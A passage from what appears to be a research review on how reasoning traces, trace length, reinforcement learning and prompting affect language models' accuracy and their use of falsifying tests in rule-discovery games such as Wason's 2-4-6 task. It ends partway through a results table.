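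The deletion experiment also suggests that words such as "wait" are not a reliable sign that a model is trying to falsify its hypothesis. They became more frequent as the gap between guess and reasoned answer grew, but much of this rechecking seems to have been repetition.

### Cutting traces short

Some of the text in a trace clearly improves the answer. In *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026) had three Qwen3 models and OpenAI's two GPT-OSS models write full traces for multiple-choice questions. They then cut each trace at every tenth of its length and made the model answer from the part before the cut. On 198 graduate-level science questions, accuracy was 31–42% with no trace and 49–73% with the whole trace. On a broader set of about 12,000 questions, it rose from 40–50% to 61–79%.

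The researchers replaced each trace with other text of the same length to test whether the models benefited only from having more text before the answer.

| Text before the answer | Change in accuracy compared with no trace (percentage points) |
| --- | --- |
| The model's own trace | +18.1 to +33.1 |
| The same tokens in random order | +0.3 to +10.8 |
| A trace for a different question | −18.4 to +3.0 |
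| Random tokens | −3.9 to +4.2 |

Length alone had almost no effect on the answers, and a fluent trace about the wrong question could make them much worse. The gains came mostly from content relevant to the question, kept in its original order. Because the model and the question stayed the same throughout, this is very direct evidence that a trace can cause a better answer.

Among complete traces, the shorter ones had higher accuracy. Accuracy rose as more of a given trace was kept, most quickly over the last 40%, where a model is most likely to reach its conclusion. That gain may come from restoring the ending, so it does not show that longer complete traces are better. Ballon and colleagues suspect that models write more when struggling, but could not control for question difficulty. If they are right, each trace helps the model answer its question, but models write the longest traces for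 the questions they most often get wrong.

The models answered between 7% and 11% of the science questions correctly with no trace but incorrectly with the full one. Some of these reversals must be due to luck, because a model that guesses among four options is right a quarter of the time and may then reason its way to a wrong answer. The models also became more confident in their wrong answers at about the same rate as in their right ones.

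Qwen3-8B's accuracy dropped sharply over the last tenth of its traces. The researchers attributed the drop to a formatting command that appeared in 27% of the traces and made the model more likely to answer "A". From the accuracy figures alone, the drop could be mistaken for an effect of thinking too long.

Ballon and colleagues also tested how well a model can recover from wrong reasoning. They took partial traces that had led one model to a wrong answer and had another, usually stronger model continue them. On the science questions, the second model reached the right answer in 43% to 68% of cases when it received the first fifth of the trace, and in 26% to 50% when it received four fifths. Questions that a model is still getting wrong after four fifths of its trace are probably harder, which would explain some of the decline. But the second model also repeated the first model's specific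 mistake more often, in 30% to 57% of cases with four fifths of the trace, compared with 15% to 33% with one fifth. Recovering from wrong reasoning seems to get harder as more of it accumulates. In the number game, this could only happen within a single turn, because the software deleted the trace before the next one.

### Forcing traces to continue

Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Does Thinking More always Help?*, made three small models reason past the point where they would normally stop. The models had 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and were distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Whenever a model was about to end its trace, the software blocked the ending and added the word "Wait". On one of the mathematics tests, accuracy rose from 82.2% to 87.3% as the average trace grew from 385 to 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70.3% at 15,980 tokens. Accuracy rose and fell in a similar way for all three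 models on three sets of problems.

The curve combines two interventions. The researchers capped the number of tokens to make traces shorter than usual, and added "Wait", sometimes many times, to make them longer. The fall therefore shows what happens when software makes a small model continue after it has finished, not what happens when a model writes 16,000 tokens because a problem needs them. Qwen3 models write about that much on competition mathematics without being forced to, and so did the newer Gemini 3 Flash in Louapre's card game, where it scored slightly better than with shorter traces. So the 2025 figures do not give a length at which models in general start to get worse.

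Ghosal and colleagues explain the curve by the spread of a model's answers. Suppose that the right answer is at a distance d from the model's typical answer, that the model's answers have a spread (standard deviation) of s, and that answers within a width of about r around the right one earn most of the reward. If both curves are bell-shaped, the average reward is

1/√(2π(s² + r²)) × exp(−d² / (2(s² + r²))).

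With d = 3 and r = 1, the average reward is 0.004 when the model always gives the same answer (s = 0), because that answer is wrong. It rises to 0.081 when s is about 2.8, because some answers land near the right one. It falls to 0.038 when s is 10, because most answers are then too high or too low. The average reward is highest when s² + r² = d². If d is smaller than r, the typical answer is already close to the right one, and any additional spread lowers the average reward.

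The 1.5-billion-parameter model's answers to two sets of problems became more varied as the researchers added more "Waits". They conclude that the early gains from longer thinking are an illusion, because the model guesses more widely without reasoning any better.

The experiments by Ballon and colleagues are evidence against wider guessing as the general reason traces help. They scored each model on its single most probable answer, so wider guessing would not have produced more correct answers, and the gains largely disappeared when they replaced the trace with unrelated text. Wider guessing is a more plausible explanation for the fall in accuracy when traces get very long. But accuracy might fall instead because repeated "Waits" lead a model to abandon right answers, which would also make its answers more varied.

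Ghosal and colleagues compared one long trace with several separate traces that used the same total number of tokens. Taking the most common answer from the separate traces raised accuracy by up to about 20%. A possible reason is that a new trace does not start from the mistakes of the previous one.

### How extra steps can harm induction

Finding a hidden rule from examples is closer to the 2-4-6 task than mathematics is, and there is evidence that reasoning models can be worse at it. In *Evaluating the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* (NeurIPS 2025), Jin, Zhang and colleagues showed eight models short records of chess, poker, dice and blackjack games and asked them to work out the rules. Some rules were ordinary and others were invented. In one chess variant, a piece moves any distance in a straight line and then one square diagonally. In one version of poker, five prime-numbered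 cards beat three of a kind.

Most models got more than 90% of the ordinary rules right. On the invented rules, the four reasoning models did consistently worse than the four non-reasoning models. For one invented chess rule, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 were right 55% to 65% of the time, while their reasoning counterparts were right less than 25% of the time.

These pairs are poorly matched. The study compared DeepSeek-V3 with a much smaller, 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, and Grok-2 with Grok-3-Mini. GPT-4o was one of the models tested and also judged whether each stated rule was correct, which may have favoured answers phrased like its own. The results show that a reasoning model can do badly at induction, but they are weak evidence that the reasoning caused the poor performance.

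In one example from the paper, OpenAI's o3 reasoned for 2 minutes 37 seconds about the poker records and wrongly concluded that hands with fewer duplicates win. With a different prompt, it reasoned for 59 seconds and found the rule about primes. But that prompt both limited output length and included instructions for breaking the task into parts, so the improvement may have little to do with length.

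Jin and colleagues also give a mathematical account of how extra steps could do harm. They treat the model's belief about the rule as a point, and each step of reasoning as a move towards or away from the correct one. If e is the remaining error, then after step k

eₖ = (1 − γα) × eₖ₋₁ + γε.

Here γ, between 0 and 1, is how strongly the model acts on the step, and α, between −1 and 1, measures how well chosen the question is that the model generated for itself at that step. An α near 1 means the question bears directly on the rule, 0 means it is irrelevant, and a negative value means it is misleading. The term ε is random error in answering the question. The model can therefore fail by generating the wrong questions, answering them wrongly or stopping at the wrong time.

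From this they derive a U-shaped curve, in which the expected error falls until the trace reaches an ideal length and then rises. But the update rule does not produce such a curve if all the steps are equally good. Squaring the rule shows that each step multiplies the expected squared error by (1 − γα)² and adds a fixed amount of noise. With γ = 0.5, α = 0.8, a noise variance of 4 and a starting squared error of 100, the error falls to 37, 14.3, 6.2 and 3.2 over the first four steps, then levels off near 1.6 without ever rising.

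The error rises again only if the later steps are worse than the earlier ones. If the model in this example runs out of useful questions after the fourth step and turns to misleading ones, so that α drops to −0.2, the squared error climbs from 3.2 to 4.9, 6.9 and 9.4. This plausibly describes a model that keeps rechecking a finished answer, or that has to continue after every "Wait". On this account, no single length is ideal for all problems, and a trace becomes too long when the model has nothing useful left to work out.

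In the games that Jin and colleagues used, this point may come early. A chess record has 10 to 12 moves and the model cannot get more, so every further reasoning step uses the same evidence. In the 2-4-6 task, by contrast, a player can propose another triple, and the answer may refute a hypothesis that fits everything seen so far. More thinking about the old triples could not refute it, but it could help the player choose a more informative new one.

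## What reasoning training changes in the trace and how that could affect testing

A trace can help a model choose a better test only if the model uses it for something useful, such as thinking of a rival rule or checking a guess against earlier answers. In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026) counted how often such behaviours appear. They gave questions on mathematics, logic, general knowledge and images to eight reasoning models and seven comparison models, all with 3 to 9 billion parameters and mostly from matching families. GPT-4o, given the question and the correct answer, then marked nine behaviours as present or absent in each of the 15,282 responses.

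Three behaviours were much more common in the reasoning models, while others, such as planning, hardly differed in frequency on text questions. The ranges reflect variation between sets of questions.

| Behaviour | Reasoning models | Comparison models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Self-correction | 21–55% | 3–15% |
| Hypothesis testing | 22–52% | 4–18% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 25–85% | 4–28% |
| Planning (two sets of text questions) | 87–91% | 84–92% |

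Longer traces give a model more chances to show any behaviour, so the researchers also compared responses of similar length. Among the text-only models, all three gaps remained in every length group except the shortest of the five, so length explains only part of the difference.

GPT-4o applied the label "hypothesis testing" whenever a model considered alternatives, separate cases or other interpretations, often signalled by words like "alternatively" or "suppose". A response that weighs two readings of a question gets the label even if it never tries to refute either. The result is good evidence that reasoning models put more alternatives into their traces, but it does not show that they would run more negative tests in a game like 2-4-6. The label is also one of the less reliable ones. When other models labelled 600 of the same mathematics responses, their agreement on it was only moderate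 (0.51 to 0.59 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

Models may not need reinforcement learning to test hypotheses and correct themselves. Nyandwi and colleagues also compared two versions of OLMo-3, a 7-billion-parameter open model, when both had been trained only to imitate example answers. The version trained on long traces tested hypotheses in 22.7% of its responses and corrected itself in 34.5%, while the other version did each in 1.0%.

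### Which behaviours go with correct answers

For each behaviour, the researchers calculated a "lift", which is the accuracy of responses with the behaviour minus the accuracy of responses without it. Hard questions could cause more hesitation and more mistakes, so the researchers also had two versions of Qwen3-4B answer 250 mathematics problems eight times each and compared attempts at the same problem. All figures below are in percentage points.

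| Behaviour | Lift, all text-only models | Same problem, reasoning version | Same problem, instruction-tuned version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Calibrated confidence | +79.6 | +30.5 | +51.8 |
| Self-correction | +12.4 | +26.7 | +7.8 |
| Hypothesis testing | +1.0 | +4.8 | +2.8 |
| Expressing uncertainty | −13.9 | +0.6 | −9.4 |

The figure for calibrated confidence is suspect because GPT-4o knew the correct answer when it judged whether a model's certainty matched the strength of its reasoning. A judge who knows that an answer is wrong will tend to find the reasoning weak and the confidence misplaced. Responses with the label were right 99.6% of the time, so the label seems to repeat whether the answer was correct more than it provides independent evidence of correctness. Nyandwi and colleagues reply that the label was rare on lucky guesses, where the answer was right but the reasoning was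 not. However, GPT-4o also decided which answers were lucky guesses.

Considering alternatives had little connection with getting the right answer, even among attempts at the same problem. It may help little on these questions, or models may do it mostly when an attempt is already going badly. Comparing attempts at the same problem controls for the problem's difficulty, but not for how well each attempt was already going.

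Self-correction mattered more in responses with at least one detected failure, where those that included it were right 39 percentage points more often. On a set of about 350 mathematics problems, reasoning models reached the right answer in 40.8% of responses with a detected failure, compared with 17.8% for the other models. These recovery rates are somewhat inflated because "lucky guess" counts as a failure and always comes with a right answer. On a set of logic questions, reasoning models recovered less often than the other models (11.1% against 24.5%) and also scored lower overall.

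A model can find an arithmetic mistake by rereading its work, but rereading rarely helps a player of the 2-4-6 task, because a rule that is too narrow can still fit every answer so far.

### The shape of a trace

Counting behaviours doesn't show how they are connected, so *What Makes a Good Reasoning Chain?* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) turns each trace into a tree. A language model first summarises the trace as a numbered list of steps. The tool then cuts the trace wherever a word such as "wait" signals a change of direction, matches each piece to one or more steps, and labels it as a continuation, an exploration, a backtrack or a check. A piece that moves on to a later step extends the current branch, while one that returns to the same step or an earlier one starts a new branch.

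The researchers collected equal numbers of right and wrong answers from five reasoning models on four sets of questions. A classifier that used only the length of each trace could tell right answers from wrong ones 69.0% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. A neural network that used the trees scored 74.7%. Its advantage over the length classifier was 7 to 15 points on a broad test of academic knowledge but less than 2 points on programming.

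Some of that advantage may come from differences in the questions, since the right and wrong traces did not have to be for the same ones. The trees also contain information about a trace's subject. With traces from one model, the same method could tell mathematics from graduate-level science 84% of the time, so it could score well by recognising subjects in which the model often fails.

Jiang and colleagues also had the network choose among ten answers to the same programming problem, which avoids this difficulty. With answers from a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the network chose a correct answer 61.5% of the time, compared with 56.9% for always taking the shortest answer. These percentages are consistent with a set of 65 problems, which would make the difference only three problems.

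In the parts of the trees that best predicted wrong answers, some models branched repeatedly at a single point, while others went almost straight to a conclusion or skipped steps. If this carries over to rule discovery, a model could produce a trace full of alternatives and checks and still test its hypotheses poorly.

### Whether reinforcement learning narrows the range of solutions

Reinforcement learning can only reward what a model already does at least occasionally. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025) defines four useful habits: checking intermediate results, backtracking after an error, setting subgoals, and working backwards from the goal. According to a survey by Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026), *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, that study found that models with these habits improved with reinforcement learning, while models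 without them gained little from the same training. None of the four is the habit of looking for new evidence that might prove an idea wrong, so training could strengthen all of them without making a model run more negative tests.

A related dispute is whether such training gives a model new solutions or makes it settle on fewer of them. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compared trained models with their base models using pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its pass@k for that problem is

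1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when both were given many attempts. The study concludes that the base models could already produce the reasoning that the trained models used.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) explains how both results can occur together. Suppose a base model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 5% of the time, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0%. Average single-attempt success rises from 17.5% to 45%. But with 100 attempts, the base model almost always solves both problems (an average of 99.7%), while the trained model solves only one.

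A model can learn to solve new problems even when its average score falls. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems during RLVR, which is reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check. Some problems that the model had failed in 256 attempts became solvable, but a larger number stopped being solvable as training continued. When the researchers trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, the model outperformed its base model at 256 attempts on difficult benchmarks. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) also found that learning from hard problems can extend what a model solves but make it forget easy ones.

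*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026), by contrast, argues that ordinary reinforcement learning mainly redistributes probability among solutions the base model already contains. The two sides disagree partly about what counts as new. A base model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts has a 77% chance of failing all 256 attempts in a test, so a "newly solvable" problem may be one the base model could already solve, but very rarely. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) presents a theorem about when the base model overtakes the trained one. Under the theorem's assumptions, this must happen if training lowers the model's success rate on the hardest problems enough, and need not happen otherwise.

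These studies count independent attempts at questions that contain all the necessary information. In a rule-discovery game, however, the model sees its earlier guesses, and a model with a narrower range might restate one idea in several wordings, as Wason's student did when proposing three versions of equal spacing. Researchers could test this conjecture by counting the distinct rules a model announces before and after reinforcement learning. Distilled models may behave differently, since the 2025 study found that distillation introduced new patterns of reasoning.

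### Five possible mechanisms

At least five mechanisms could link reasoning to success in these games. All are conjectures when applied to rule discovery, and several could operate at once.

| Mechanism | Predicted effect on success | Predicted effect on the I:C ratio |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Better tracking of past results | Rises, mainly after testing begins | Falls if careless negative tests disappear |
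| More alternative hypotheses | Rises | Can move either way |
| Tests inside the trace | Rises, or needs fewer outside tests | Falls |
| Training that favours checking over attacking | Rises where checking is enough, but not when the guess is too narrow | Falls |
| General ability | Rises | Rises if the model sees that negative tests are needed |

Better tracking is probably the simplest explanation of the Qwen3 results in the number game. A model with a trace can compare a guess with every earlier triple and drop the guess if any answer contradicts it. Together with fewer careless tests, this would produce more wins after testing begins and a lower ratio, as Jhaveri and colleagues observed. They already have a Python function for each announced rule, so someone could run them on all the earlier triples and count the contradictions. If tracking is the explanation, contradictions should be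 much rarer with thinking on.

Remembering past answers explains less of the result in FalsifyBench, where the best reasoning models ran far more negative tests than the instruction-tuned ones. It does not by itself lead a model to test cases that its hypothesis excludes.

### Alternatives that the model does not announce

The next mechanism is plausible because alternatives appear more often in reasoning traces, and because of results from a version of the number game in which Jhaveri and colleagues listed 12 possible rules. With thinking on, the three Qwen3 models found the rule in 69%, 79% and 77% of these games, far more often than in the main game. A player who ignored the evidence and made five different guesses from the list would succeed 42% of the time, so guessing from the list does not explain all of the success. But the models also didn't have to come up with the right rule themselves,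 which may have helped more than having rivals to compare.

Having alternatives in mind need not raise the I:C ratio, because a test can be useful without conflicting with the announced guess. Suppose a player has seen (2, 4, 6) and announces "increasing even numbers", but is also considering "rising by two". Four possible tests compare as follows:

| Test | Fits the announced rule? | Fits the unannounced rule? | Counted as | Decides between them? |
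| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (8, 10, 12) | Yes | Yes | Positive | No |
| (2, 4, 10) | Yes | No | Positive | Yes |
| (1, 3, 5) | No | Yes | Negative | Yes |
| (6, 4, 2) | No | No | Negative | No |

If the answer to (2, 4, 10) is yes, "rising by two" is false, and if it is no, "increasing even numbers" is false. Either answer eliminates one of the two rules, as with (1, 3, 5), but the test counts as confirmation in the I:C ratio. The test (6, 4, 2) raises the ratio even though it cannot separate the two rules. If one of the rules is right and the player thinks them equally likely, (2, 4, 10) and (1, 3, 5) each give the player one bit of information, and the other tests give none.

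A model with a low ratio could therefore still be doing a good deal of sensible testing. But if the hidden rule is Wason's "any increasing numbers", the answer to (2, 4, 10) is yes, which rules out the unannounced rule but not the announced one. The player still needs a negative test such as (1, 3, 5) to discover that the announced rule is too narrow. To find out how often the ratio misses useful tests, researchers could look in each trace for rules the model considered but did not announce, and check whether its next triple distinguished them from the announced rule.

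### Tests inside the trace

A model could also try to refute its guesses within the trace. For example, if (9, 5, 1) has already fitted the hidden rule, the model can reject "all prime" without a new test, because 9 is not prime. It may try to refute several guesses this way before it announces one, and then use the outside test to confirm the one it announced. The I:C ratio would count only that last test, not the earlier attempts at refutation.

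Unlike better tracking, this explanation predicts that work in the trace replaces work outside it. The number game gives little sign of this. Excluding games won on the first guess, the published averages imply that Qwen3-14B took about 12 tests to win with thinking on and 14 with it off, while Qwen3-32B took about 17 with it on and 16 with it off. These estimates are rough, and the models probably won harder games with thinking on, which could hide a reduction in tests. Comparing only games that a model won in both modes would be fairer.

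In any case, tests in the trace cannot fully replace outside ones, because an imagined triple comes without an answer.

### Training that favours checking over attacking

Rewarding correct answers could teach a model to confirm an answer more readily than to challenge it. Suppose the model's first answer is right with probability q. A challenge turns a wrong answer into a right one with probability a, and a right answer into a wrong one with probability b. Challenging then changes the chance of a correct final answer by

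(1 − q) × a − q × b.

With a = 0.3 and b = 0.1, challenging the first answer raises accuracy by 18 points when first answers are right 30% of the time, but lowers it by 2 points when they are right 80% of the time. The break-even point is 75%. On these invented figures, reward would encourage challenges early in training and discourage them once most first answers are right. A habit of not challenging, learned late in training, would then be a poor fit for the number game, where even the best possible first guess is right only about a quarter of the time.

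Some evidence fits this account. In tests of vision models on mathematics questions, Nyandwi and colleagues found that the gain from self-correction fell from 30.0 points in a model with 2 billion parameters to 5.9 in one with 32 billion, as would be expected if the larger model had fewer mistakes to correct. Yet 61% of the larger reasoning model's responses still contained self-correction, so training had not eliminated it. Hu and colleagues report research suggesting that reflection in a trace mostly confirms the existing answer and rarely changes it. In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) describe DeepSeek-R1 repeatedly reconsidering earlier approaches, which they call "rumination", and note that its repeated checks can lack variety.

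This account does not easily explain the results for the OpenAI models in FalsifyBench. If OpenAI also trains its models largely by rewarding correct answers, such rewards cannot be enough to make a model avoid negative tests. Marjanović and colleagues found a possible clue in mathematics problems, where Qwen3 reasons similarly to DeepSeek-R1 but GPT-OSS follows a very different pattern. In the rule-discovery studies, Qwen3 in thinking mode ran few negative tests, while GPT-OSS-20B ran mostly negative ones. The two models played different games, so this may be a coincidence. Comparing traces from both model families on the same game would help show whether it is.

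### General ability

The remaining possibility is that stronger models are better at many tasks, including choosing tests. This could produce the correlation between negative tests and success in FalsifyBench even if neither caused the other. It would also explain why the two small reasoning models did worse than every instruction-tuned model.

More capable models do not always do more negative testing, though. With thinking on, the largest Qwen3 model won about twice as many number games as the smallest, but their I:C ratios were nearly the same. The larger model may have found better patterns or drawn better conclusions from the answers it received.

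GPT-5.2-Chat ran a smaller share of positive tests in the games it won than in those it lost. Differences in ability between models can't explain this either, but differences between the games might. Comparing several attempts by one model at the same game would rule out that explanation, as the same-problem comparison did for mathematics.

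## Whether seeking falsification causes success

Models that run more negative tests tend to win more games, both in the regression by Bertolazzi and colleagues and within each group of models in the number game. But differences in general ability, or in how hard the games are, could produce the same pattern. A better test is to change how a model chooses its tests and see whether it wins more often. Jhaveri and colleagues did this by giving models two prompts that psychologists had already tried on people, and by fine-tuning models on examples of better testing. Success usually rose, but both methods also changed other things, so it is hard to tell whether falsification was the reason.

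### Two prompts that help people

Branchini, Burro and Bianchi (2023), in *Training People to Think in Opposites Facilitates the Falsification Process*, gave 120 people the 2-4-6 task. Half of them first did a short training exercise with shapes, which taught them to list the features of an example, pick one, and propose a set with the opposite feature. If all the shapes had straight sides, they should try curved ones. If the new set still fit the rule, the rule did not require straight sides. For 2, 4, 6, the same method leads to testing odd numbers, uneven gaps and descending numbers.

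In the trained group, 78% found the rule within three guesses, compared with 37% of the untrained group. Trained people took longer to find it but varied their tests more, and 95% of them tried at least one descending set, compared with 60% of untrained people.

The benefit could have come from listing the features alone, so *Thinking in opposites improves hypothesis testing performance in Wason's rule-discovery task* (Branchini, Bianchi and Burro, 2025) added a group that listed features but did not look for opposites. Only 38% of that group succeeded, so looking for opposites seems to matter. The results for the other two groups are identical to those from 2023 (47 and 22 successes out of 60), so the later study may include the same participants, in which case it is not an independent replication.

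The other prompt, Dual-Goal, comes from the version of the puzzle in which players look for two rules, one for DAX triples and one for MED triples. Gale and Ball (2006), in *Dual-goal facilitation in Wason's 2–4–6 task*, report that this version raises success from about 20% to over 60%. Their analysis suggests that it works by leading people to try at least one descending triple.

This is odd if falsification is what helps, because a descending triple cannot refute a guess that is too narrow. An earlier experiment by the same researchers, reported in *Contrast-Class Cues and Dual Goal Facilitation in Wason's 2-4-6 Task* (Gale and Ball, 2005), may explain it. They gave students 2, 4, 6 as an example of DAX and a second triple as an example of MED. Each student then tried ten triples and made one guess at the rule. Seventeen of 23 students found the rule when the MED example was 6, 4, 2, but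 only 4 of 20 did when it was 4, 4, 4. In a follow-up, 8 of 22 found it when the example was 9, 8, 1.

In the main experiment, successful students did not get more "MED" answers than unsuccessful ones (4.6 versus 5.2 out of ten). They also tried about as many rising triples with uneven gaps (0.7 versus 0.6), which would refute "rising by equal steps". But they tried far more descending triples (3.8 versus 1.4). Gale and Ball argue that the contrast between 2, 4, 6 and 6, 4, 2 draws attention to the order of the numbers. If so, a negative test can help by suggesting a better hypothesis, even if it does not refute the current one. The evidence is limited because most of the successful students had been given 6, 4, 2 as an example, which could explain both their descending triples and their correct answers.

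Telling people to look for evidence against their hypotheses has had mixed results. Branchini and colleagues report that such instructions helped in a card game and in the DAX and MED version of the puzzle, but not in the original version. However, in an experiment described in the team's 2023 paper, the instructions helped in the original version too.

### The same prompts in language models

The Think-in-Opposites prompt instructs the model to pick a feature of the example, imagine a triple with the opposite feature, and test it. It also explains what each answer would mean and includes the advice to "test triples that both confirm and contradict your current idea". The Dual-Goal prompt instructs the model to give a DAX rule and a MED rule at every guess, and the answers to tests are "DAX" or "MED" instead of yes or no. Only the DAX rule counts towards success.

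The table gives averages over the six thinking settings and the five settings without thinking.

| Setting | Prompt | Task success | Change in percentage points | Mean I:C ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thinking | Plain | 42% | | 0.30 |
| Thinking | Think-in-Opposites | 55% | +12.3 | 0.46 |
| Thinking | Dual-Goal | 57% | +14.8 | 0.65 |
| No thinking | Plain | 19% | | 0.44 |
| No thinking | Think-in-Opposites | 25% | +6.3 | 0.50 |
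| No thinking | Dual-Goal | 13% | −6.0 | 0.46 |

All four changes in success are statistically significant, but the I:C ratio rose reliably only in the thinking settings. Because the models and games stayed the same, the results are good evidence that the prompts caused the changes in success.

A model may need a reasoning trace to act on the advice. The required format left non-thinking models no room to name a feature and its opposite, whereas Branchini's participants wrote both down before each test. Giving these models an extra line for this would show whether they can use the strategy when they have room to write.

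When models ran without thinking, a higher ratio did not reliably bring more success. Under Dual-Goal, Qwen3-8B's ratio rose from 0.35 to 0.57, but the number of games it won after a wrong first guess fell from four to none. In the Blicket game, Think-in-Opposites raised Qwen3-32B's ratio from 1.00 to 1.33, but its success rate fell from 64% to 56%. A negative test is useful only if the model chooses it well and draws the right conclusion from the answer.

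The link is stronger with thinking on. Across the 12 combinations of model and prompt, larger increases in the ratio tended to come with larger increases in success (a rank correlation of about 0.5). This is consistent with negative testing being part of the cause, but 12 related results are weak evidence.

QwQ-32B does not fit that explanation well. Think-in-Opposites raised its success from 50% to 59% but left its ratio almost unchanged, at 0.36 and 0.37. Dual-Goal more than doubled the ratio, to 0.81, but raised success about as much as Think-in-Opposites did, to 58%. Each gain is only six or seven games, so it could be due to chance. The overall ratio also doesn't show that, under Think-in-Opposites, the ratio rose from 0.66 to 0.91 in won games and fell from 0.31 to 0.27 in lost ones. Still, the results provide no evidence that the extra negative tests under Dual-Goal helped QwQ-32B.

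Each prompt supplies a whole strategy, so several parts of it could have caused the improvement. Think-in-Opposites instructs the model to vary one feature at a time and explains how to interpret the result, which could help even if the share of negative tests stayed the same. Both prompts also lengthened most models' traces. Qwen3-8B wrote 58% more tokens per turn with Think-in-Opposites and almost twice as many with Dual-Goal. Length probably doesn't explain all of the improvement, because Qwen3-14B improved under Dual-Goal while writing almost no extra text.

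### When extra negative tests do not help

The effect of Dual-Goal depended heavily on the hidden rule. These are averages over the six thinking settings:

| Type of hidden rule | Example | Success, plain | Success, Dual-Goal | I:C, plain | I:C, Dual-Goal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sign | All positive | 14% | 72% | 0.18 | 0.57 |
| Order | Descending | 31% | 45% | 0.31 | 0.59 |
| Odd and even | All odd | 26% | 38% | 0.30 | 0.64 |
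| Number properties | All prime | 65% | 57% | 0.50 | 0.87 |

The percentages are approximate because the published results by type add up to slightly fewer wins than the overall results, but the differences between types are large. The ratio rose for every type of rule, but success rose fivefold for rules about signs and fell somewhat for rules about number properties. QwQ's success on number properties dropped from 76% to 52% as its ratio rose from 0.93 to 1.53.

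The breadth of the rules may explain the difference. A negative test refutes a guess only if the triple fits the hidden rule, and some of the number-property rules are very narrow. In the range the researchers drew their examples from, about 0.2% of triples are all prime, 0.1% all end in 1, and fewer than 0.01% are all cubes. Almost any triple that breaks the player's guess will also break these rules, so the player gets the "no" it expected. By contrast, 12.5% of triples are all positive. A model that sees three positive numbers may keep proposing positive numbers, and having to describe the MED triples gives it a reason to try negative numbers.

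This matches Klayman and Ha's analysis, which predicts that negative tests help when the guess is too narrow or partly off target but not when it is too broad. The other two number-property rules, "contains a prime" and "at least one multiple of 3", are much broader. If breadth explains the pattern, Dual-Goal should have done better on those two than on the three narrow ones.

### Training models on test turns

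Jhaveri and colleagues also tried to teach Qwen3 models to use the strategy without the prompt. A teacher model first played 1,600 training games of 45 tests each, which gave 72,000 examples. Each example contained the game up to that test, followed by the teacher's reasoning trace and the triple it chose. The researchers kept all the tests, including those from lost games and those after the teacher had found the rule.

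They then replaced the teacher's prompt with the plain one and trained a student model to reproduce the response. If x is the game so far and y₁, y₂, … are the tokens the teacher wrote, training reduces

−Σ log p(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁),

which is smallest when the student gives a high probability to each token in turn. The teacher's announced rules appeared in x, as part of the game so far, but the student did not learn to reproduce them. Finally, the students played the 80 test games with the plain prompt and thinking on.

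| Student | Source of the training examples | Task success | I:C ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | No fine-tuning | 21% | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-8B | Itself, with Think-in-Opposites | 35% | 0.31 |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B, with the plain prompt | 44% | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B, with Think-in-Opposites | 59% | 0.38 |
| Qwen3-32B | No fine-tuning | 41% | 0.14 |
| Qwen3-32B | Itself, with Think-in-Opposites | 64% | 0.33 |

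When Qwen3-32B learned from its own Think-in-Opposites turns, its success rate rose by 22.5 points (p = 0.0003) and its ratio more than doubled. This fits the view that seeking falsification causes success.

Qwen3-8B gained just as much, 22.5 points, from fine-tuning on the larger model's ordinary turns. Its ratio did not rise reliably (p = 0.18), and the larger model's own ratio was only 0.14, so Qwen3-8B is unlikely to have learned to seek falsification from it. Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on its own Think-in-Opposites turns doubled its ratio but raised success by less, 13.8 points, which was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.053). So fine-tuning can improve success substantially without changing negative testing much.

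The students may have learned what kinds of rule to expect. The test rules were new, but many closely resembled the training rules. For example, the students trained on games with "ascending", "all even" and "all end with 6", and the test games included "descending", "all odd" and "all end with 1". Even ordinary turns from a stronger model would teach a student to consider such rules.

A fairer test of the strategy compares the two 8B students that learned from Qwen3-32B, since the main difference between them is whether their teacher had the Think-in-Opposites prompt. The prompt raised the student's score by another 15 points, from 44% to 59%. This difference falls just short of statistical significance by a rough calculation, but it suggests that the strategy helps beyond making the student familiar with the rules.

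The students' traces may also have changed in length, since they learned to reproduce the teacher's whole trace. The study reports no token counts for the fine-tuned models, but the teachers' averages give some indication. With the plain prompt, Qwen3-32B wrote about 1,030 tokens per turn, slightly fewer than the untrained 8B model's 1,090, so longer traces are unlikely to explain the gain from training on those turns. It wrote about 1,450 with Think-in-Opposites, so longer traces could explain part of the gain in the students trained on that output.

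### Transfer to blickets and mathematics

The Blicket game is a better test of whether the students learned a general strategy, because knowing which number rules to expect doesn't help there. Fine-tuning raised Qwen3-32B's success rate by 20.3 points, from 57% to 77% (p < 0.0001), and its I:C ratio from 0.54 to 0.88. The model had never trained on the Blicket game, so this is probably the best evidence that a model can learn a way of testing and use it elsewhere. Giving the original model the Think-in-Opposites prompt worked even better, with 86% success.

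None of the 8B students improved reliably on the Blicket game. Even the one that had nearly tripled its success in the number game gained only 6 points (p = 0.15). Most of what these students learned therefore seems specific to number rules.

Jhaveri and colleagues next gave two sets of hard mathematics problems to the models that had learned from their own Think-in-Opposites turns. After each wrong answer, the model received an automated message that the answer was wrong, with a request to review its work, up to five times. They counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right.

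| Model | AIME 2025, original | AIME 2025, fine-tuned | Beyond AIME, original | Beyond AIME, fine-tuned |
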